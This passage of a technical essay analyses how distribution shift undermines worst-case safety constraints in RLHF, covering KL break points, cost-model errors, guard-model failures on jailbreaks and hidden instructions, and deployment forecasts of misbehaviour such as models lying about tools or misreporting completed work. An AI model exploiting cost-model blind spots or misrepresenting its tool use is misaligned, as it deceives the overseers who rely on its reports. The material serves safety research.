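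KL(Q ‖ P) ≥ h′ log(h′/h) + (1 − h′) log((1 − h′)/(1 − h))

The right-hand side is the binary KL divergence between the two rates. For a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 to rise to 2.5 times its level, the right-hand side has to be only

0.00025 × log 2.5 + 0.99975 × log(0.99975/0.9999) ≈ 0.00008 nats

In the other direction, a radius of 0.01 nats allows the rate to reach about 0.38%, or 38 times its original level.

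| Harm rate in training | Least divergence for 2.5 times the rate | Highest rate at a radius of 0.01 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.092 | 14.5% | 1.4 |
| 1% | 0.0080 | 2.7% | 2.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.00079 | 0.82% | 8.2 |
| 0.01% | 0.00008 | 0.38% | 38 |

For rare harms, the divergence needed to multiply h by a given factor is nearly proportional to h, since the rest of the traffic hardly has to change.

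The inequality is exact when the harm comes from prompts that always cause it and Q only makes these prompts more common. If the harm is spread over many prompts that each cause it only occasionally, the shift must be larger, about twelve times as large in the running example.

A single KL radius is a poor fit for both common and rare harms. A radius of 0.01 keeps a harm with a 10% base rate below 15%, but could let a harm with a 0.01% base rate rise to 38 times that rate. Cutting the radius to 0.00008 limits the rare harm to 2.5 times its base rate, but excludes any shift that raises the common harm from 10% to 10.5% or more. Combining the harms in one cost score does not help. Suppose a rare harm occurs at a rate of 0.01% and has a cost of 100, while a common one occurs at 1% and has a cost of 1, so each adds 0.01 to the average cost. At a radius of 0.01, the worst-case average cost is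 about 0.38 from the rare harm alone and 0.027 from the common one alone, so the rare harm would dominate the constraint.

Developers can give each harm its own constraint and radius, or they can cap the likelihood ratio instead. A cap of 2.5 keeps every harm rate to at most 2.5 times its original level, however rare the harm is.

### Reporting the break point

A developer can also put off choosing a radius, finish the model first, and then report the smallest shift that pushes its cost over the limit. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, recommend this because people find it easier to name an intolerable cost than a plausible KL divergence. They compare this approach to the argument that smoking causes lung cancer, which convinced people partly because an unmeasured factor would have had to be implausibly strong to explain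 the association.

For a KL ball, the break point is

sup over η > 0 of { d/η − log E_P[exp(f/η)] }

which is the earlier dual formula solved for the radius. In the running example this is the familiar 0.0143 nats. Few readers have a feel for nats, so a report should add that this corresponds to a risky share of 9.1%.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler rescale the same quantity to run from 0 to 1 as exp(−KL), where values near 1 mean that a tiny shift is enough to push the model over its limit. They suggest treating anything above 0.6 as a warning. The model in the example scores 0.986. To score 0.6, it would have to meet its limit with 38% risky prompts. They also compute the value for shifts in one variable at a time, which could show whether a language model is more sensitive to shifts in language or in topic.

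Policies can rank differently by break point than by average cost. Namkoong and colleagues compared job-scheduling policies in a simulated queue. A deep reinforcement-learning policy had the lowest average cost, 1,869 against 1,904 for a simple rule, but the simple rule had the higher break point, 0.236 against 0.225. The simple rule also held up better when they changed the arrival and service rates in five ways.

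The estimated break point needs a confidence bound, because sampling error can make it too large. A bound is fairly easy to compute, since any fixed η in the formula gives a valid lower bound. The developer can choose η on one part of the held-out prompts, compute an upper confidence bound B on the average of exp(f/η) on the rest, and report d/η − log B. If the developer knows f for 4,000 prompts, of which 200 are risky, the lower bound is 0.0105 nats at 90% confidence. With 40,000 prompts, it rises to 0.0131 nats.

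Knowing f requires many responses per prompt. With only one response per prompt, the developer can use that response's cost in place of f. This is conservative, but it makes the bound much lower. If 24 of 4,000 responses are unsafe, the bound is only about 0.00036.

Without such a bound, the estimate can be badly wrong for rare harms. If one prompt in 10,000 always leads to harm and the rest never do, about two-thirds of samples of 4,000 prompts will contain no harmful prompt, which makes the estimated break point infinite. Namkoong and colleagues prove that for costs with long tails, every estimator converges more slowly when the threshold is high.

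The KL break point also covers only prompts that P can produce. In *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024) define a break point based on optimal transport, which lets both the data points and their weights change. For text, this brings back the problem of choosing a distance between prompts.

### Measuring the divergence between two sets of prompts

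A break point or a radius is of little use unless the developer can measure how far real traffic has shifted, but KL divergence between two collections of text is hard to estimate. Counting whole prompts, which also fails for importance weights, gives an infinite estimate.

Estimating the divergence from topic counts gives a finite number, but it can be too high or too low. Two independent samples of n prompts from the same distribution, sorted into K topics, have an estimated divergence of about (K − 1)/n. With 100 topics and 5,000 prompts in each sample, that is 0.02 nats, which is more than the break point in the running example even though the distribution hasn't changed. The estimate also misses changes within a topic. Suppose risky prompts remain 5% of the total, but the harder kind goes from 40% of risky prompts to all of them. The true divergence is then at least 0.046 nats, but the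 estimate is zero if the labels only separate risky from ordinary prompts.

A classifier trained to separate old prompts from new ones can estimate the KL divergence without a choice of topics. If the two samples are the same size, the estimate is the average log-odds the classifier gives the new prompts of being new. But this average depends heavily on the prompts the classifier is most certain about. If it gives 1% of the new prompts a probability of 0.999999 instead of 0.9999, the estimate rises by 0.046 nats, over three times the break point. Few classifiers are accurate to that many decimal places. Cauchois and colleagues describe estimating likelihood ratios as "likely impossible in high-dimensional scenarios".

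The expected cost depends only on the distribution of f, a single number per prompt, and the divergence between two distributions of f is never larger than the divergence between the underlying prompt distributions. For a cost constraint, the developer can therefore compare past months more reliably by their costs than by their texts, provided that the cost model scores the responses from each month correctly. The resulting radius applies only to the model that produced the responses, so the developer has to measure it again after retraining.

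## Cost-model errors on unfamiliar prompts

Every constraint so far limits the cost that a learned model assigns to the responses, while the developer's aim is to limit the harm itself. Let c\*(x, y) be the true cost of a response, as careful human judges would score it, and let f\*(x) be its average over the policy's responses to x. Then

E_Q[f\*] = E_Q[f] + E_Q[f\* − f]

The first term on the right is the learned cost under Q, and the second is the cost model's average error. A worst-case constraint keeps the first term at or below d for every Q in the ambiguity set but does not limit the second.

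In the running example, suppose that 10% of deployed prompts are in a language on which the cost model is inaccurate, while 90% follow the training mix. The policy answers prompts in that language unsafely 20% of the time, but the cost model flags only a tenth of those unsafe answers. The learned cost is 0.9 × 0.595% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.74%, which meets the 1% limit, but the true cost is 2.54%.

Adding such prompts to the training set helps little if the cost model stays the same, because the worst-case weights also depend on the learned cost. At the η of the earlier KL example, a risky prompt gets 1.9 times the weight of an ordinary one, and a prompt in the new language gets only 1.13 times. With the true cost, the prompt in the new language would get 3.6 times the weight of an ordinary one.

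### Bounding the error after a shift

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound this kind of error for reward models, and the argument carries over to costs unchanged. Let D₀ be the distribution of the prompt–response pairs used to fit the cost model, and let D(x, y) = Q(x)π(y|x) be the distribution in deployment. Write e for the error c − c\*, and ε for its root-mean-square size under D₀. Reweighting D₀ to D and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

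|E_D[e]| = |E_D₀[(D/D₀) e]| ≤ √(E_D₀[(D/D₀)²]) · √(E_D₀[e²]) = √(1 + χ²(D ‖ D₀)) · ε

The square root in front of ε is the coverage factor. It equals 1 when the distribution has not shifted, and it grows as deployment moves towards pairs that were rare in the labelled data. If the learned cost under Q is at most d, the true cost is at most d plus the coverage factor times ε.

Suppose costs are 0 or 1 and the cost model misjudges 1% of labelled pairs. Then ε is √0.01 = 0.1. If the risky share of prompts rises from 5% to 20% and the responses to each prompt stay the same, the factor is √1.47 = 1.21, and the bound on the error is 12.1 percentage points. Lowering the bound to 0.4 points would require a cost model that misjudges only about one pair in 92,000.

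The bound is loose even without a shift, when it allows an error of 10 points although the average error cannot exceed 1. Subtracting the mean first, as in the formula for the chi-squared ball, gives a tighter version:

|E_D[e]| ≤ |mean of e| + (standard deviation of e) · √χ²

If all the mistakes are missed harms, this comes to 1 point without a shift and 7.8 points with one. That is still far too much for a limit of 1%.

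Both versions require D₀ to cover everything that occurs in deployment. If a style of jailbreak has no labelled examples, the factor is infinite. Tang and colleagues also point out that developers normally can't determine ε from pairwise preference labels, because ε measures the distance from the true score. A developer with absolute labels on held-out pairs can estimate ε, to the extent that the labels are correct.

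### Policy training as a source of shift

D₀ and D are distributions over prompt-response pairs, so the coverage factor depends on both prompts and responses. Tang and colleagues show that it is at most the product of two factors. The first depends only on the change in prompts. The second depends on how far the policy has moved from the policy that generated the labelled responses, measured at the prompt where the two differ most.

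The second factor exceeds 1 once training changes the policy, even if the prompts stay the same. It can also be large. The KL divergence of D from D₀ is at most log(1 + χ²), so the coverage factor is at least exp(KL/2). Hounie and colleagues trained one average-constrained model whose KL divergence from its reference model was 5 on ordinary instructions. If the reference model had written the labelled responses, the factor would be at least 12 for those instructions, and with ε = 0.1 the first bound would exceed 100%.

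Training can shift the policy toward the cost model's errors, because it rewards responses with a low learned cost, including harmful ones that the cost model misses. For a dangerous request, these responses are often more helpful than harmless ones, so training favors them. The KL penalty limits this drift. Labelling new responses from the current policy addresses the cause by bringing D₀ closer to D.

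### Pairwise comparisons and absolute labels

The cost model in Safe RLHF learns from comparisons of which response is more harmful, together with a label that marks each response safe or unsafe. Pandit and colleagues argue that the comparisons can overwhelm the labels. In their toy example, a very safe response has a cost of C₁ = −0.9, and annotators consistently find a second safe response slightly more harmful. With N comparisons and K labels, the best cost C₂ for the second response satisfies

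K · σ(C₂) = N / (1 + exp(C₂ − C₁))

C₂ reaches 0.1, on the unsafe side of zero, when N is about 2K. K responses allow K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so Pandit and colleagues conclude that five responses are enough.

The count is doubtful because it treats all ten comparisons among the five responses as comparisons between the same two. The Safe RLHF loss, as the same paper writes it, also includes a label term for both responses in every comparison. With N = K, the solution is C₂ ≈ −0.45, which correctly classifies the response as safe.

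The measured errors are stronger evidence. Pandit and colleagues replaced the comparisons with a classifier, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that learns only whether each response is safe or unsafe and outputs a score from 0 to 1. They trained it on the Safe RLHF training data and compared the two cost models on 1,000 test examples from the same source:

| Cost model | Unsafe responses flagged | Safe responses flagged |
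|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 534 of 534 | 422 of 466 |
| Classifier with absolute labels | 526 of 534 | 22 of 466 |

They attribute many of the false alarms to keywords. The older model scored advice to call a locksmith as unsafe, apparently because the advice mentioned picking a lock.

False alarms are the safer mistake for the constraint alone, because they make the learned cost higher than the true cost. But they are a poor training signal, because the policy receives almost the same penalty for a harmless answer as for a harmful one. When Pandit and colleagues changed only the cost model, human evaluators judged 75.3% of responses safe, up from 64.0%. Adding their fixed penalty raised the share to 93.6%. The prompts came from their own evaluation set.

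In a separate test, a version of the classifier trained on 2,500 curated examples rated 898 of 1,000 responses from the finished policy safe, but human experts found 56 of those 898 unsafe. The classifier therefore missed unsafe responses amounting to 5.6% of all 1,000 responses, and the true unsafe rate was at least that high.

### What "certifiable" covers

The theorem behind the name Certifiable Safe RLHF concerns the learned cost, averaged over the training prompts, for a policy that exactly maximises the penalised objective. If rewards are at most R_max in size and the penalty weight λ is at least R_max/ε, with ε now the tolerated excess, the expected learned cost is at most d + ε. (The proof takes the best permitted policy to have a non-negative reward. If rewards can be negative, the weight may have to be twice as large.)

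If rewards are at most 1, keeping the excess below 0.1 percentage points would require a weight of 1,000. Pandit and colleagues instead chose a moderate weight by experiment, and in one ablation a weight of 30 already made the model much less helpful. A trained network is also unlikely to be exactly optimal.

A second guarantee applies when the model answers. The system generates N candidate responses and picks the one with the highest reward after a penalty for learned cost above d. If at least one candidate meets this limit and λ is large enough, the chosen response's learned cost exceeds d by at most ε. This holds for each prompt separately, so a change in the prompt mix cannot break it, but it again covers only the learned cost. With ten candidates for each of 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of the chosen responses safe. Increasing N can do harm if the scores contain errors, because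 a larger pool is more likely to include a bad response that the cost model mistakenly scores well.

Neither guarantee limits true harm. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their training examples cannot cover all the unsafe prompts that occur in practice, and that their models may become unsafe as jailbreaks evolve.

### Robust estimation of the cost model

A developer can also make the cost model robust. Mandal and colleagues do this for the reward model in the first stage of their method, using the same kind of batch weights as in the policy stage. To adapt this approach to a cost model with absolute labels, a developer would choose the weights that maximise the cost model's weighted loss on each batch of labelled prompt–response pairs, then update the model to reduce that loss.

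Mandal and colleagues prove that, for linear reward models, on the order of 1/ε² steps with batch sizes of about the same order are enough to bring the worst-case loss within ε of its minimum.

With the usual cross-entropy loss, this would directly bound the error. If the cost model gives the correct label probability p, its error is 1 − p and its loss is −log p, which is at least as large. So if the average loss is at most B for every distribution in the ball, and D lies in the ball, the true cost exceeds the learned cost by at most B.

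B is unlikely to be small enough to help. In a total variation ball of radius 0.1, the worst-case distribution can move 10% of the probability to a single pair. If the cost model gives each label a 50% probability on even one labelled pair, its loss there is 0.69, so B is at least 6.9 percentage points. Mislabelled pairs can have much higher losses, and the worst-case distribution moves probability to the pairs with the highest loss.

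Robust training did not make the reward models in the experiments better at judging safety. On the safety questions of a public benchmark, the models scored 81.0% with standard training, and 80.8% and 80.9% with robust training at radii of 0.1 and 0.2. Accuracy on reasoning rose from 66.8% to 71.4% at a radius of 0.2. At larger radii both accuracies fell sharply, with safety at 71.2% for a radius of 0.4 and 48.2% for a radius of 1.

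Larger weights increase the influence of existing labels on the cost model. If no labelled pair is in Yoruba, or none uses a certain disguise, reweighting adds no information about which of those responses are harmful.

### Safety classifiers on new kinds of text

Most of the evidence on unfamiliar text comes from guard models, classifiers that screen prompts or conversations for harm. They are similar to cost models, though a cost model may have an easier task when a disguised request leads to an openly harmful answer.

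In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), Fomin trained classifiers to recognise malicious prompts from language models' internal activations, using 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts. He measured their performance by AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, and 0.912 when each dataset in turn was left out of training and used for testing. The classifiers seem to have partly learned to recognise the datasets. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including several forms of reweighting, and none closed the gap.

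Error rates also depend on the prompt's format. In the same study, the guard model LlamaGuard caught 97.4% of openly harmful requests, but only 28.9% of jailbreaks and 27.4% of malicious instructions hidden in material such as emails. *Poly-Guard* (2025) isolates the effect of wording by adversarially rewording unsafe texts that five guard models had all flagged. The most robust of the five missed 19.8% of the reworded texts.

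Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten guard models on public prompts and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Some of the other declines are less informative, because 93% of the new prompts were harmful while the public set contained many harmless ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but it caught only 21.8% of harmful prompts overall, so the different mix explains most of its decline. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 82.0% overall, so the mix does not explain its decline. However, the new prompts were few and designed to evade detection.

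*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on conversations in English and ten African languages, together with written rules that the assistant had to follow. It reports F1 scores, which combine the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard scored 97.3 in English and 84.9 when only the conversation was in an African language. With the rules translated too, it scored 78.3, and the 120-billion-parameter version fell from 95.1 in English to 52.0. PolyGuard, a multilingual model, did not decline but scored only about 60 throughout. The translations came from Google Translate, so translation errors may account for part of the drop.

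The clearest evidence on the value of new labels comes from a commercial guard model. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) retrained the model six times as new threats appeared in customer traffic. Each time, they added 2,000 to 2,800 synthetic examples of one threat and harmless look-alikes. The table gives F1 scores on each threat.

| Threat | Original model | Just before its own examples | Just after |
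|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

The original scores are low partly because Ming and colleagues selected threats that the model had let through. But examples of earlier threats raised the score on a later threat by at most 11 points, and examples of that later threat then added another 11 to 74. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) use a benchmark of 32,460 samples to argue that one guard model struggles with many kinds of threat because each needs a different decision boundary. The last version in the table nevertheless scored at least 96 on all six threats,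 so a single model can handle several kinds of threat if it has labelled examples of them.

The original model caught only 42.6% of harmful gambling requests, but it also blocked 66.9% of harmless role-play requests. If a cost model caught 42.6% of unsafe responses and raised no false alarms, a true cost of 2.3% would appear as 1%.

New labels are useful only if someone notices they are needed. A rival method that adapts when prompts look unusual never adapted to the two kinds of misinformation, because they read like ordinary text. Translation can cheaply supply labels for new languages, but not for new kinds of harm. *CREST* (2025), for example, describes a classifier trained on safety data in 13 languages and intended to cover 100.

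A developer can estimate the missing term directly by having people check a random sample of deployed responses that the cost model rated safe. If they find no harm in 2,300 responses, the true unsafe rate among such responses is at most 0.1% with 90% confidence. This bound applies to the policy and traffic at the time of sampling.

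## Whether real deployment shifts fall inside the sets

A worst-case constraint is guaranteed to hold in deployment only if the real prompt distribution lies in the ambiguity set. The most direct evidence of how far that distribution shifts comes from OpenAI, where researchers had new models respond to conversations that users had begun with older models.

### Old conversations, new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They cut conversations off after a randomly chosen user message and had a newer model write the next response. A grader model then checked that response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad responses is a forecast of the new model's failure rate,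 which the researchers compared with the rate after release. Some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses, were:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in deployment | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
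| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

(In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web.)

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), forecasts from recent production data were too high or too low by an average factor of 1.75, with a median of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the old rates would continue, but they were better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

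Users account for only part of this error. To isolate that part, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer openings from both GPT-5.2's deployment and its own. If each opening counts as a prompt x, the two failure rates are E_P[f] and E_Q[f] for the same policy, so their difference is the effect of the shift alone. The rates differed by at most a factor of about 2.5 in any category.

Larger errors came from the simulation, which did not fully reproduce the production system. This was the main reason the forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. This kind of error changes f but not the prompt distribution, so no ambiguity set over prompts protects against it. Any developer who measures f in a test environment that differs from the product has the same problem.

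A factor of 2.5 is small for a forecast of rare events but large for a safety limit. The model in the running example reaches its 1% limit when its average cost rises by a factor of 1.68, and a factor of 2.5 would bring the cost to 1.49%. The factor does not determine the size of the shift in nats. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 responses can become 2.5 times as common under a shift of only 0.00008 nats, but the actual shift may have been thousands of times larger, because most changes in what people write have no effect on that harm. Some of the 2.5 may also be noise, since a sample of 200,000 conversations contains only about two cases of a harm that occurs at a rate of 1 in 100,000.

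The study covers only part of OpenAI's traffic. It leaves out Temporary Chats, employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the coding agent Codex, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The GPT-5.4 conversations come from the second and third weeks after release, so they don't show any slower change in how people used the model. Williams and colleagues also warn against reading the results as evidence of robustness to step changes in what models can do, such as new tools.

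Misbehaviour rates varied a good deal even without a new model. In the median category, they varied more within a single deployment than from one deployment to the next, though the reverse was true in the categories with the most variation. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of the variation within a deployment, so it doesn't reflect changing traffic alone. Still, a developer who set a radius by comparing one release with the next would probably underestimate ordinary variation. Williams and colleagues suggest that sampling only the latest traffic would reduce the error from shifted openings.

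They also tried much older openings from WildChat, a public collection of user conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75 to 2.44, a mild increase for data two to three years old, at least for the kinds of failure that occur in ordinary chat.

### How fast prompts drift

The prompts change much more than these failure rates do. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) splits the English part of WildChat by time, user type and region. It compares samples of 1,000 prompts using MAUVE, which sorts text embeddings into clusters and compares how often each cluster occurs in the two samples. A score of 1 means the samples look alike, and a score near 0 means they have almost nothing in common.

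They also measured the effect on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on prompts from one side of the split and a second copy on prompts like those in the test. GPT-4o then chose the better of the two copies' answers to each test prompt.

| Split | MAUVE | First copy loses | First copy wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.96 | – | – |
| Earlier and later months | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
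| Types of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Regions | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Both drift and losses grew with the number of months between training and testing. Across the three splits, however, MAUVE was a poor predictor of losses. User types differed less than time periods did, but losses were twice as frequent in the split by user type. The splits are not quite comparable, because in the test over time the second copy also learned from the earlier months. The judge rated the quality of answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about harm.

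Topic shares make it possible to put a rough number on the KL divergence. According to Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Whatever else changed, the divergence between those two months is at least

0.73 × log(0.73/0.53) + 0.27 × log(0.27/0.47) = 0.084 nats

which is almost six times the radius at which the limit in the running example breaks. A ball that contains this change has to have a radius of at least 0.084, and its worst case for the model in the example is a rise in risky prompts from 5% to 16%. The developer would pay for protection against a tripling of risky prompts in order to cover a move from office work to everyday questions, which may not have affected safety at all.

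Shifts can also be faster. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), a study of Australian conversations in WildChat, one topic category grew from 34% of conversations in January 2025 to 60% in June. The divergence over those five months is at least 0.14 nats, though monthly shares for a single country may be noisy.

A cap on the likelihood ratio handles both changes better. Non-work messages became 1.38 times as common and the Australian category 1.77 times as common, and the limit in the example holds as long as no kind of prompt becomes more than 1.82 times as common. However, the cap must also hold for every narrower category, and these can grow much faster than the broad ones.

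Group sets capture a shift only if the groups are drawn along the lines of the change. Chatterji and colleagues found that the shift away from work-related use came mostly from existing users, not from newcomers behaving differently. A developer who grouped users by join date would have missed most of this shift because it happened within the groups.

### Attack benchmarks and ordinary traffic

Safety tests often use prompts that no ordinary user would send. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The average similarity between prompts within the benchmarks was 0.18 by word frequencies and 0.19 by sentence embeddings, compared with 0.057 and 0.055 between benchmark prompts and real queries.

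Some of this gap is inevitable, because ordinary queries are so varied that any narrow collection will differ from most of them. But the gap matters when applying test results to deployment. Suppose a model fails only on a kind of prompt that makes up 0.01% of the distribution a benchmark is sampled from but 99% of real traffic. A benchmark of 520 prompts would then contain no such prompt about 95% of the time, and the model would pass. Kaur concludes that a test with no failures places no upper limit on harm in deployment without an assumption that links the two distributions. An ambiguity set is one such assumption.

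The same comparison shows that distance between texts may indicate little about harm. Kaur also measured distances between whole collections, including a version of the Wasserstein distance. The two benchmarks were 0.014 to 0.022 apart and 0.014 to 0.020 from the real queries. A ball around AdvBench just large enough to contain HarmBench could therefore also contain ordinary traffic.

None of these figures measures the distance between the benchmarks and real attacks. LMSYS-Chat-1M samples ordinary use, and attacks are only a small part of what a deployed model receives. If attacks were 1% of traffic and resembled the benchmarks perfectly, the average similarity to all traffic would rise only from 0.055 to about 0.056. An attack benchmark can be far from ordinary queries and close to real attacks, as its designers intend. Measuring the distance to real attacks would require a large public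 collection of them, and Kaur knows of none.

### Which sets contain which shifts

The table sorts deployment shifts by what changes. It assumes that the developer has set the radius or the permitted shares in advance, and that importance weights come from a recent sample of deployed prompts.

| What changes | KL ball | Wasserstein ball | Group shares | Importance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of familiar prompts | Inside if the radius is large enough, which measured drift suggests is often not the case | Inside if the prompts that grow are close to those they replace | Inside if the groups match the change and the intervals are wide enough | Correct for the sampled period |
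| Topics or languages new to the model | Outside if P never produces them | Inside only if the embedding places them near familiar prompts | Outside if they have no group | No training prompts to weight |
| Tools and length of agent sessions | Not covered, because f changes | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Users' behaviour in response to the model | Inside until the response outgrows the radius | Same | Covers changed shares but not new tactics | Out of date once users respond |

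#### New topics and languages

A language that is rare in training is a borderline case. If its share rises from 0.1% to 5%, the KL divergence is 0.15 nats, which is large but finite, and each prompt in that language gets an importance weight of 50. A held-out set of 4,000 prompts would still have an effective sample size of about 1,200, but only four of those prompts would be in the language, and they would have to represent 5% of deployment.

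Entering a new country can have a similar effect even when the language stays the same. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its title with the paper by Chatterji and colleagues, studied India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It found that self-reflection and emotional conversations made up 5.5% of the Brazilian sample but were not among the 15 largest topics in any of the other three countries. The samples are uneven, but a developer who used data from those three countries to set the permitted share of emotional conversations could easily set it too low for Brazil.

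Some researchers build the set from changes they expect instead of using a ball. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) does this for prediction models, and trains on invented examples that the current model handles badly. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) argues that divergence balls perform poorly because they are limited to the data the developer already has, and uses generative models to produce alternatives. For prompts, a language model could write translations, risky requests disguised in new ways, and questions on new subjects, and the constraint could cover every mixture of these with the original prompts. Such a set contains prompts that P never produces, but only those that the developer anticipated or the generator produced.

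Rewording is the easiest new variation to anticipate. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* describes models that refuse a harmful request in plain words but comply when the same request is worded adversarially. It trains models on several versions of each task and pulls performance on the open-ended versions towards performance on those with checkable answers, which raised consistency on unfamiliar versions by 33%. If training makes f nearly the same for every wording, a shift in wording has little effect, whether or not the shift lies in the set.

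#### New tools and longer sessions

Suppose an agent's typical task takes 100 steps and each step has a 0.01% chance of doing harm, so about 1% of tasks cause harm. A new tool lets the agent work for 200 steps on the same requests, and the rate rises to about 2%. Because the requests are unchanged, their KL divergence and Wasserstein distance from P are zero and every importance weight is 1. The shift therefore lies at the centre of every ambiguity set over opening prompts, even though it doubles the rate of harm.

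The guarantee fails here because the covariate shift assumption no longer holds. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) makes the same point about ordinary prediction problems, where a single cause often changes both the inputs and their relation to the outcome. A developer could also define the ambiguity set over tool results, as in robust constrained reinforcement learning, but would have to know what the new tools return and how long the sessions will run.

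Old chats are a poor substitute for agent traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat to forecast failure rates for five OpenAI models. Six of the 19 categories were closely related to agent work, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed work, and forecast errors in those six were about 37 times as large as in the rest. A few extreme misses may account for much of that figure, since the average error across all the misalignment categories was 3.6. Two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, so the dataset contains little that resembles a long session.

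Recent agent sessions work better. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 internal coding sessions and had a language model simulate the tools, so that the new model could not touch live systems. When the simulator had access to the original session, the code, past tool responses and read-only services, another model mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Without that access, it did so 11.6% of the time. Replay is therefore practical for tools that are already in use, but it cannot supply sessions with a tool that nobody has used yet.

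*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a case of this problem at OpenAI, where limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks produced failures that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures before restoring it.

### Users who respond to the model

People change what they ask as they learn what a model can do. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) followed participants' conversations and found that they covered more topics over time, with a marked rise after the release of GPT-4o, and turned to more sensitive subjects, such as health and mental health. The prompt distribution Q then depends on which policy the developer releases, but the ambiguity sets described so far do not.

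Research on performative prediction studies this dependence. *Performative Prediction* (2023) reviews the field and describes the response with a distribution map, which assigns to each model θ the distribution D(θ) that follows its release. The map is ε-sensitive if

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖

for every pair of models, where W is the Wasserstein distance. A developer who knew ε could put a ball of radius ε · ‖θ − θ′‖ around current traffic and be sure that it contained the traffic of the next model. Nobody appears to have measured ε for a language model. The distance between two sets of weights would also be a poor yardstick, because a small change in weights can open or close a jailbreak.

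The running example shows what can happen without such a forecast. Suppose that the share of risky prompts is 2% plus half of the model's unsafe rate on those prompts, because people send more of them when they get unsafe answers. The developer trains on a 5% risky share, right up to the cost limit, which allows an unsafe rate of 18.1% on risky prompts. After release, the risky share climbs to 11.1% and the average cost to 2.1%. Retraining on the new traffic lowers the unsafe rate to 8.2%. The risky share then falls to 6.1%, and the next round of training allows an unsafe rate of 14.8%. After release, that model also exceeds the limit, with an average cost of 1.5%.

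The swings shrink, and the process settles at an unsafe rate of 11.6% and a risky share of 7.8%. At this stable point, retraining on the traffic that the model attracts produces the same model. A group set that allowed risky shares up to 11.1% would have kept the cost within the limit from the first release and held the unsafe rate at 8.2% throughout, but the model would have been less helpful.

*Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) combines the two ideas by centring the ball on the distribution that the deployed model brings about, so the set moves with each release. It distinguishes the stable point from the optimum, as the two may differ. A developer finds the optimum by predicting the response to every candidate model. Those predictions are likely to be wrong, and Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, prove guarantees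 for a robust solution when the true distribution map differs from the assumed one.

The standard distribution map depends only on the current model, so releasing the same model twice leads to the same traffic. This may describe ordinary users fairly well once their use of a product has stabilized, but it does not describe attackers, who build on what they learn about a model.

### Attackers who keep searching

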